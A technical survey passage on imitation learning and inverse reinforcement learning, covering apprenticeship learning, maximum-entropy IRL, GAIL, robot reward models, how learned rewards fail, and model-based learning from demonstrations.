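Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests thinking of the reward weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner, and of each new policy as an attempt to fool it. The article also notes that this can go wrong if the learner is less capable than the expert. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may come to use stars to identify the human player. The learner then chases stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

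### Guarantees and experiments

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems. The first limits the number of rounds before the algorithm stops to

$$O\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right).$$

The second gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's reward with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

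Both depend on the number of features, not the number of states, but they are still large. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a run can earn at most 100. With 64 features, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 demonstrations.

In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward. The learner could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and took it in a random direction. They compared the algorithm with three ways of copying actions directly. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the expert had moved in each direction there. The reward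 learner approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The first copying method needed far more, and the other two never reached that level because their rules were too crude to represent the expert's policy.

The comparison favors the reward learner because it was given the exact effects of every action, which the direct methods didn't use, and because the true reward was a weighted sum of its features. Abbeel and Ng showed that small departures from such a sum cause only a small additional loss, but the designer still has to think of the right features.

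The driving test used a simulated highway where the learner's car was faster than all the others. One researcher demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, using 15 features for lanes and distances, and a person then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learner | Weight on collisions |
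|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty (hits as many cars as possible) | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, swerving off the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The learned policies recognizably reproduced every driving style. The weights also mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. There was no true reward to measure against, so the results are evidence of imitation but not of good driving.

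Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that a learner that matches the expert's features performs almost the same as the expert, shortcomings included. They assumed that the designer knows which features are good, so that no weight is negative, and looked for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the expert. In the lane example, suppose both lanes are good and the expert wastes a quarter of the discounted time on the shoulder, so that $\mu_E = (2, 1)$. Abbeel and Ng's learner would also spend a quarter of its runs on the shoulder. A mixture of five eighths right lane and three eighths middle lane gets $(2.5, 1.5)$, which is better by 0.5 for any nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds such mixtures by repeatedly raising the weights of features on which the learner does worse than the expert.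 The number of rounds it needs grows with $\log k$ instead of $k \log k$.

### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Many rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Many mixtures of policies can also have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the choice among behaviors by picking the most random distribution over paths that matches the expert's average features. If the outcome of each action is certain, this distribution has the form

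$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\,\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f$ adds up the features along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely.

The maximum-entropy model handles inconsistent experts well. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and another takes 12, and 27 of 100 drivers choose the slower one. If the reward is a weight times travel time, both choices are optimal only when the weight is zero. The maximum-entropy model fits the data with a weight of about −0.5 per minute, which gives the faster route a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73\%$.

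Training maximizes the log probability of the demonstrated paths. Its gradient is the expert's average features minus the model's, so the weights stop changing when the two averages match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. Listing all paths would take too long on a real road network, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backward from the possible end points to get the probability of each action, then forward from the start to calculate how often the model visits each state. When actions have random outcomes, the method needs an approximation.

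They applied it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The models had to predict the route of a new trip from its start and destination:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
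| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model uses weights that make the expert's route clearly better than all others, and such weights are hard to find if drivers disagree. The action-based model assigns probabilities at each intersection separately. If one road leads straight to the destination and another splits into two equally good routes, the action-based model gives the three routes 50%, 25% and 25%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. The maximum-entropy model's gain over the action-based model was statistically significant but small.

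### Adversarial imitation

These methods rely on someone choosing good features. Giving every combination of state and action its own feature could avoid this. The feature expectations then become the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action there. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proved that learning an unrestricted reward by the maximum-entropy method and then optimizing it yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. If the goal is only to imitate the expert, a learner can therefore be trained to match that measure directly.

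An exact match would be a bad goal with limited data, because it would forbid every state missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, instead trains a second network, the discriminator, to judge whether a state and action came from the learner or the expert. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator $D(s,a)$ to be closer to 1 on the learner's data and closer to 0 on the expert's.
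3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, using $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost to minimize.

For each action in each state, the best possible discriminator $D$ outputs the learner's share of all visits by the learner and the expert. If the learner takes an action three times as often as the expert, $D = 0.75$ and the cost, $\log D$, is −0.29. If the expert takes it three times as often, the cost is −1.39, so the learner shifts toward that action. Once the two match, $D = 0.5$ and the cost is −0.69 everywhere, so the discriminator can't serve as a reward for teaching another robot the task.

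Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the more complex tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavior cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Methods that model the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged figure. Behavior cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simulated arm.

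The advantage of learning a reward over cloning the expert's actions depends on demonstrations being scarce. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) report that simple cloning matches the expert on similar simulated tasks with 25 demonstrations. They had to replace some of the learner's actions with random ones to make the tasks hard enough for a comparison.

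### Rewards from ordinary supervised learning

Training a policy against a changing discriminator can be unstable. *SQIL* (2019) takes a simpler approach with fixed rewards. It assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated states and 0 to everything else, then runs standard reinforcement learning. Unlike behavior cloning, this gives the learner an incentive to return to the demonstrated path after a mistake. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying on that path forever earns a total discounted reward of 10. A state from which the learner needs two steps to get back has a value of $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, and a state from which it never returns has a value of 0.

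SQIL's drawback is that its labels stay the same as the learner improves, so the learner's good behavior still counts as 0. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes a sharp drop in SQIL's performance to these fixed labels and proposes a version that updates them.

Another option is to use the output of a success classifier as the reward. This is a network trained on labeled images to detect whether a task is finished, and it can be applied to new attempts and sometimes to new tasks. But *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal that arrives only at the end doesn't show whether the robot is getting closer, standing still or undoing its work. In a long task, a robot may practice for a long time before it first succeeds.

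Progress models give feedback throughout a task. The easiest way to label their training data is by time, so frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$. The network learns to predict this number from the images and usually a written instruction. The robot's reward can then be the change in predicted progress, so moving from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.3, and moving back to 0.2 gives a reward of $-0.3$.

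Elapsed time is a rough measure of progress. If a person pauses for 20 frames of a 100-frame video, the progress label still rises by 0.2. When a robot has to move several objects, the image looks nearly the same each time it picks one up, so a model without memory can't determine how many are left. A model trained only on successes may also learn to recognize elapsed time instead of progress. Researchers therefore create artificial failures by cutting videos short, playing them backward or pairing them with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of someone shelving a cup becomes a failure when it is paired with an instruction to open a drawer.

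Since 2025, most new robot reward models have built on large vision-language models, which process images and text together:

- *RoboReward* (2026) introduced models trained to score how well a robot had completed a task. The version with 8 billion parameters was the most accurate overall of 22 models on a test set with labels that people had checked, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.
- Robometer learned from over a million robot trajectories. According to *Yuheng* (2026), its training combined time-based progress labels with comparisons between trajectories.
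- *TOPReward* (2026) needs no extra training. It asks an existing video model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the score. It tracked progress across a new benchmark of 130 real manipulation tasks.
- *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapted one model to estimate progress, detect completion and compare states. The researchers also used its progress scores to decide how much each example should count in behavior cloning, on four physical tasks with two kinds of robot.

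RoboReward provides the most direct evidence that such models help robots learn. Reinforcement learning with more accurate rewards produced better policies, both in simulation and on real robots. But even the strongest general-purpose models were much less accurate on some robots and scenes than on others, and small reward errors could noticeably affect the policy.

It is less clear which training methods are responsible for the improvement. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared several of them using the same base model, data and test environments, and concluded that much of the apparent improvement could come from differences in data and network design. Zhang and colleagues add that a better policy doesn't prove that the reward measures progress accurately, because exploration and how the robot resets between attempts also affect the result.

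### Does a learned reward prevent compounding errors?

A learner can avoid error that grows with the square of the number of steps by comparing its own runs with the expert's. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues consider a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. If the learner's average reward per step is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every candidate, then its total true reward over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$ below the expert's, up to a constant. For methods that use only the expert's states, the worst-case gap is of order $T^2\varepsilon$.

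In the earlier junction example, a cloned policy with an on-expert error of 0.1% could take the wrong road in 10% of its 100-step runs. A discriminator trained on those runs can detect that the learner spends about 10% of its time on the wrong road, where the expert never goes. To reduce this difference to 0.1%, the learner must take the wrong road in only about 0.1% of its runs, and it then loses 0.1 points per run on average. Matching is therefore harder than predicting actions, and the better bound applies only if the learner achieves it. Unlike DAgger, however, matching needs no further help from the expert.

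A learned reward can also help a learner allow for its own weaknesses. Swamy and colleagues describe a world with three rows, where the goal is to stay in the top two and the expert always stays in the middle one. Suppose the learner has a 10% chance of slipping down a row at the second step. A cloned policy copies the expert and goes straight at the first step, and over 100 steps it loses 9.9 points on average. If the reward depends only on being in the top two rows, a learner that has tried out its later behavior will move up at the first step, so that a slip only returns it to the middle row.

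These bounds don't explain why adversarial imitation sometimes succeeds with a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, studied tasks in which a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out, as when a walking robot falls over. If the demonstration doesn't show what to do in some early state, the learner can still infer the right action, because only that action lets it reach the states where the expert spends the rest of the run. If each step is worth up to 1 point, the execution error with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $N$ demonstrations is at most about $\min\{1, \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}\}$, however long the task is.

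This relies on being able to tell from later steps whether an earlier action was right. Xu and colleagues constructed tasks in which actions don't affect the next state, so each step is a separate problem. The error can then reach about $T\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}$. Ignoring constants, with 100 states, 10,000 demonstrations and 1,000 steps, the error can reach 100 points instead of 0.1.

Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning can also avoid compounding errors if its policy class contains the expert. Interaction may then help mainly by reducing the number of demonstrations the learner needs. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyzed a method that learns the reward from demonstrations and the dynamics from its own runs. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$, where $\mathcal{R}$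 is the set of possible rewards. For cloning a stochastic expert, the number grows with $\log|\Pi|$, where $\Pi$ is the policy class. If these logarithms are 10 and 1,000, the reward learner's bound is 100 times lower. Li and colleagues also proved that the learner still needs some demonstrations no matter how much it interacts. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* leaves open the benefits and limits of interaction.

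### The cost of interaction

GAIL needed about as many simulator steps as Ho and Ermon had used to train the experts with the true reward. Each change in the learned reward creates a new reinforcement learning problem, and these problems can be harder than imitation. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a branching tree in which the expert always goes left. The learned reward may by chance favor another end point as well as the expert's, and the learner then has to search the whole tree to find it. Swamy and colleagues proved that standard methods can need on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ interactions, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps. With two actions and 50 steps, that is about $10^{15}$.

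Typical tasks are far easier than this. One method in *The Virtues of Pessimism* also uses the expert's data when it updates the policy, and it reached 90% of the expert's performance on four simulated tasks after 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. That many steps are easy to run in a simulator, but a real car that acts ten times a second would need 19 to 42 hours of driving, much of it before its policy has learned to drive.

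The search becomes much shorter if the learner can start its practice runs from states in the demonstrations, because it then only has to find good actions near the expert's path. The number of interactions per round grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. But this again trains the learner mainly in the expert's states, and Swamy and colleagues proved that errors can then grow quadratically. Their practical method, FILTER, mixes these starts with ordinary ones. It learned faster than standard adversarial imitation in four of five simulated environments. Starting half the runs from the expert's states worked better for walking, while starting all of them there worked better in mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way. The method requires putting the learner into any recorded state, which is possible in most simulators but not on a road full of traffic.

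## How do learned rewards fail?

Abbeel and Ng's learner can perform about as well as the expert without identifying the expert's true reward. This is enough if the learner acts in the environment where it learned. But learned rewards are attractive partly because people can reuse them with another machine or in another place, and then errors in the reward matter.

### One behavior, many rewards

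Many rewards can fit the same observed policy, including a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this as a key difficulty and suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward but still leaves many others to choose from.

Suppose a bedroom, a hall and a kitchen are in a row, and at each step a person can stay put or move to a neighboring room. The person always walks to the kitchen and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, at least three rewards explain this:

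| Reward per step in bedroom, hall, kitchen | Best policy with all doors open | Best policy from the hall if the kitchen is locked |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Go to the kitchen and stay | Anything |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Go to the kitchen and stay | Stay in the hall |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | Go to the kitchen and stay | Return to the bedroom |

Even if the bedroom is worth 0.5 per step, staying there earns 5 in total, while walking to the kitchen earns 8.6. Recordings made with the doors open therefore can't show what the person would do if the kitchen were locked.

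*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. An expert who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but not by how much, and leaves the reward almost unconstrained in states they never visit. An expert who makes random mistakes reveals more, provided that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. In the earlier route example, the share of drivers on the slower road implied a weight of about −0.5 per minute, but if all of them had taken the faster road, any negative weight would fit.

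Some ambiguity about the reward remains even with a noisy expert. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the expert's behavior doesn't change.

Additions to a reward that cancel at one discount factor may not cancel at another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a choice between going straight to a goal and taking a detour through a middle state. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the net change is $90 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0$. With 0.95 it is −5, so a learner would avoid the detour even if the expert slightly preferred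 it. If the additions were larger, a smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect.

Small changes in the dynamics can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a step to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. A reward of 1 for every landing averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing diagonally. If steps to the left have the opposite rewards, an expert on the slippery grid behaves the same way under both reward schemes. But on dry ground, where every step goes straight, the second scheme makes the learner go left instead of right. The same thing happens if only 1% of the expert's steps slip and the rewards are −1 for landing directly to the right and 199 for landing diagonally.

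Skalse and Abate proved that, under the usual models of experts, such reversals remain possible after any change in the dynamics, however small. This is a worst-case result, and the grid example needs a reward that depends on where a step lands. Considering only rewards that depend on the current state and action would rule out that example, but the true reward must also have this form. Some ambiguity can remain even then, as in the three rooms, where the rewards depend only on the current state. A more direct remedy is to watch the expert in several environments, for example with the kitchen locked as well as open.

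### Separating goals from mistakes

Watching an expert in more environments may not reveal their reward if they make systematic mistakes. Suppose a driver always takes a 12-minute road past a lake instead of a 10-minute road through town. The driver may enjoy the lake, or may wrongly believe that the lake road is faster.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a function that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't exclude these explanations:

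- The planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Any sensible explanation, with planner $p$ and reward $R$, also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. If we define the planner $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. The opposite explanation describes a driver who wants the reverse of what we thought but chooses actions as if trying to avoid getting it.

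Preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude these, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding one short instruction to any such program makes it generate the policy, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The three explanations in the list add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. The mirror image adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so simplicity can't distinguish those two either.

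The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three in the list because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, it has to account for irrelevant numbers influencing how much people will pay for something, a bias that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. The lengths also depend on the programming language. A language designed around the sensible explanation could make it the shortest, but the designer would already need to know that explanation.

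They conclude that we need assumptions that don't come from observing behavior, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. We might assume, for instance, that people usually get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the explanation that a seemingly competent person wants the opposite of what they pursue and always chooses badly, but not the explanation that people want to do exactly what they do.

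The maximum-entropy model makes a stronger assumption, that worse choices are exponentially less likely. Other researchers have modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite Shah and colleagues (2019), who tried to learn the pattern of mistakes from data but found significant practical difficulties.

Another option is to ask people which of two runs is better. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons between short pieces of behavior can determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. But this requires people to make errors in a precisely known way, and more often when the two pieces have similar rewards. Choosing an answer is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies if people consistently misjudge what they see.

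If the aim is only to imitate the expert, the learner can avoid this problem by matching the expert's behavior without trying to identify the goal, as GAIL does. But the learner then copies the expert's mistakes too. If the driver took the lake road by mistake rather than to enjoy the lake, the learner will still take it.

### When the model of the expert is wrong

A wrong assumption about the expert's mistakes can reverse the inferred goal. Suppose drivers dislike travel time with a weight of −0.5 per minute, as in the route example, but believe that the 12-minute road takes 9 minutes. They correctly believe that the other road takes 10. About 62% will choose the slower road, because $1/(1+e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$. A learner that assumes they know the real times will infer a weight of +0.25 per minute, as if they preferred longer trips. More recordings will make this estimate more precise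 without correcting it.

Skalse and Abate studied which errors in the model of the expert are safe. If the model assumes a perfectly optimal expert, no error is guaranteed to be safe. A model in which better actions are more likely can have the wrong amount of randomness and still rank all policies correctly. It can also have the wrong kind of randomness and still find the best policy, as long as, in every state, the expert sometimes takes each action and takes the best actions most often. The misinformed drivers violate this condition because most of them choose the slower road.

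None of the usual models of the expert guarantees an accurate reward if the learner assumes a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong dynamics, for the same reasons as in the detour and slippery grid examples. These theorems allow for any reward, however strange, so they don't predict the typical error. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the expert led to large errors in the reward, but more accurate models reduced them. A more accurate model can therefore help in practice, even without a guarantee.

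### What optimization does to a reward

A learned reward that is accurate on average can still be a poor target for optimization, because optimization favors policies whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and their learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy with the highest learned reward will be overrated by about 3.2 on average.

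Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks. They learned rewards from comparisons rather than from demonstrations alone. To create the data, they added different amounts of noise to a trained expert's actions and used the true reward to decide which of two runs was better. Each learned reward was based on 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy with the learned reward and another with the true one:

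| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was higher for the bad policies than for the good ones, so weak optimization doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, which scored 45.0 under the learned reward but −42.7 under the true reward. The policy trained with the true reward scored 3.4 under the learned reward and −5.6 under the true one.

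The feeding task shows how such an error arises. Almost every run in the data brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. If $d$ is how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimeters, the rewards $-|d|$ and $-d$ are identical when $d$ is positive. But if the spoon is 20 centimeters behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −20 and $-d$ is +20. The learned reward behaved more like $-d$, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head and even behind it.

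This is causal confusion in the reward instead of the policy. In the reaching task, the true reward didn't depend on joint angles and speeds, but the learned reward could use them. Removing these inputs greatly improved the policy. However, a designer doesn't always know which inputs are irrelevant, and the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how good the policy would be. Tien and colleagues found that even rewards with over 99% accuracy sometimes led to bad policies.

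An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin.

### Rewards for staying alive or ending early

In adversarial imitation, even the sign of the reward can cause failures. Let $p$ now be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Minimizing GAIL's cost is the same as maximizing the reward $-\log(1-p)$, which is never negative. A run earns nothing more once it ends, so the learner has an incentive to prolong it.

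Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the run ends. Suppose the learner goes back to state 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator then gives these rewards:

| Step | Share of the expert's steps | Share of the learner's steps | $p$ | Reward |
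|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 to state 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| State 2 to state 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns $0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$. The path with the loop earns about 2.44 because it twice collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2. The discriminator correctly identifies the step back as unlike the expert's behavior, but the lowest reward it can give is zero.

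Using $\log p$ as the reward causes the opposite problem, because $\log p$ is never positive. If a walking robot imitates the expert perfectly, $p$ is 1/2 at every step, and a 1,000-step walk earns about −693 without discounting. If the robot falls after ten steps, it earns a higher total, about −46, even if $p$ is as low as 0.01 at each step.

The reward $\log p - \log(1-p)$ can be positive or negative. But early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the learner, so most rewards are negative and the learner may again end its runs early.

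These biases can also make a method look better than it is. In some of the walking tasks on which researchers commonly test adversarial imitation, the agent mainly has to avoid falling over, so any positive reward encourages the right behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore point out that success on such tasks is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned a good reward.

Their remedy is to treat the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert's runs end there too. Reaching the goal earns a high reward if the expert does it, and falling earns a low reward if the expert doesn't, so designers don't have to choose the sign of the reward for each task.

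### Robot reward models and real failures

Robot reward models have to judge many failed attempts during reinforcement learning, but most robot datasets consist mainly of successes. *RoboReward* tested how much it helps to add artificial failures, such as shortened videos, to the training data. Its smaller model, which scored attempts from 1 to 5, was off by 0.85 points on average with the artificial failures and 1.45 without them. Both versions also trained on real failures from one type of robot. On that robot the error was about 0.8 either way, so the real failures from a single robot were not enough for the others.

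The larger RoboReward model was accurate enough to improve a physical robot arm on two new tasks, though less than a person's judgments did. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

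*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported much less favorable results in a later test. It collected 124,354 simulated attempts by a general-purpose robot policy, about 70% of them failures, including slipped grips, wrong objects and repeated attempts. It then measured how often each reward model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 50%. RoboReward 8B did so 52% of the time, despite its strong results on its own benchmark, and Robometer did so 75% of the time.

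Zhao and colleagues' own models exceeded 99%, but those models were trained on other attempts at the same tasks in the same simulator. The comparison shows how badly a reward model can transfer, rather than which training method is best. Artificial failures may be part of the problem, because a shortened video of a success shows competent movement and never a dropped object.

Detecting success wasn't enough to produce the best policies. In reinforcement learning on five tasks, a learned reward for progress and success led to an average success rate of about 40%, similar to the rate with the simulator's own success signal. Adding penalties for predicted mistakes raised the average to 50.6%. The penalties gave the robot information about what had gone wrong, which a success signal doesn't provide.

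### Covariate shift in the reward

A learner that practices with a learned reward can correct its actions in states the expert never showed, but only if the reward is accurate there. Covariate shift now affects the reward instead of the policy. This can be more harmful, because an optimizer searches for states that the reward overrates, whereas a car trained by behavioral cloning drifts toward the shoulder by accident.

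One remedy, as with DAgger, is to collect labels for what the learner does. If someone compared a successful feeding to a run that ends with the spoon behind the person's head, the next version of the reward could correct the error. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting broader data and repeatedly asking people for such comparisons. Adversarial methods update the reward without further human help, but the final reward may not be worth reusing. A fixed reward is easier to reuse, but each new policy that optimizes it may run into errors that earlier policies never reached.

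## Can the learner model how the world responds instead?

A learner with a reward can look for good actions by trial and error. If it also has a dynamics model, it can try actions in the model first and carry out only those that look promising.

### Forward and inverse models

The dynamics models described so far are forward models, because they predict the next state. An inverse model works out the action from the states before and after it. Schaal (1997), in *Learning from Demonstration*, gives an equation of motion that can serve as both. It describes a pole of length $l$ that stands on a robot's hand and leans at an angle $\theta$ from upright:

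$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - a\cos\theta}{l}.$$

Here $\ddot\theta$ is the pole's angular acceleration, $g$ is gravity, and $a$ is the hand's horizontal acceleration toward the side the pole leans to. Used as a forward model, the equation predicts that if a 1-meter pole leans by 0.1 radians and the hand doesn't accelerate, the pole will be falling about 0.1 radians per second faster a tenth of a second later. Solving for $a$ gives an inverse model. If the pole leans by 0.1 radians and its angular speed isn't changing, the hand must be accelerating at about 0.98 meters per second squared. When the pole is horizontal, $\cos\theta = 0$ and the hand's acceleration doesn't affect the rotation, so an inverse model can't recover that acceleration from the pole's motion.

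To plan with a forward model, a program simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each and picks the sequence with the highest total. In model predictive control, the robot carries out only the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again.

### A robot that swings up a pendulum

In Atkeson and Schaal's task, a pendulum hangs from a robot's hand, and the robot must swing it upright by moving the hand sideways. Atkeson's *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes one version of the experiment. A person demonstrated the movement in front of two cameras, and a robot arm with seven joints repeated the person's hand motion. The pendulum didn't get even halfway up, because the same hand motion had different effects when the robot performed it.

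The robot needed a different hand motion to make the pendulum move as it had in the demonstration. Atkeson therefore used a cost that covered the pendulum as well as the hand:

$$\sum_k \|x_k - x_k^d\|^2 + u_k^2.$$

The state $x_k$ contains the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and the hand's position and velocity. The demonstrated state at the same moment is $x_k^d$, and $u_k$ is the hand's acceleration. The robot learned the forward model from its own attempts. For each prediction, it fitted a small local model to the most similar recorded moments, without using an equation for the pendulum.

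Planning with this model was difficult at first. A planner that strictly obeyed the model needed a starting trajectory that also obeyed it, and long simulations often ran off to absurd values. Atkeson let the planner depart from the model at a price, by adding a penalty to the cost of each step:

$$\lambda\,\|x_{k+1} - f(x_k, u_k)\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the forward model. Any $\lambda$ from 100 to 100,000 worked about equally well. With $\lambda = 0$ the model had no influence and learning failed, while a very large $\lambda$ brought the original problem back.

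The first planned attempt raised the pendulum a little higher than the copied motion had. The robot added this attempt to its data and planned again, and the next attempt, its third trial overall, succeeded. A separate controller then kept the pendulum balanced for several minutes. Atkeson and Schaal also found it useful to adjust the task based on its results, without the model, to make up for errors in the model's structure.

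Schaal compared several ways to use five successful demonstrations of a simulated pendulum swing-up task. A learner that started with a copy of the demonstrated policy swung the pendulum up right away, but took as long to master balancing it as a learner without demonstrations. Fitting a model to the demonstrations didn't help either if the learner used it only to choose its next action. But when the learner also practiced five times in the model after every real trial, it needed only two or three real trials.

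When a physical robot learned to balance a pole, a 30-second demonstration reduced the number of trials it needed from 10 or 20 to one. People rely partly on memory when they balance a pole, and the robot's vision lagged by about 120 milliseconds, so a policy fitted to the person's visible actions could easily be unstable. Schaal considered the pole's dynamics, which don't depend on the person's memory, the most trustworthy thing to learn from the demonstration.

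### Learning to fly a helicopter

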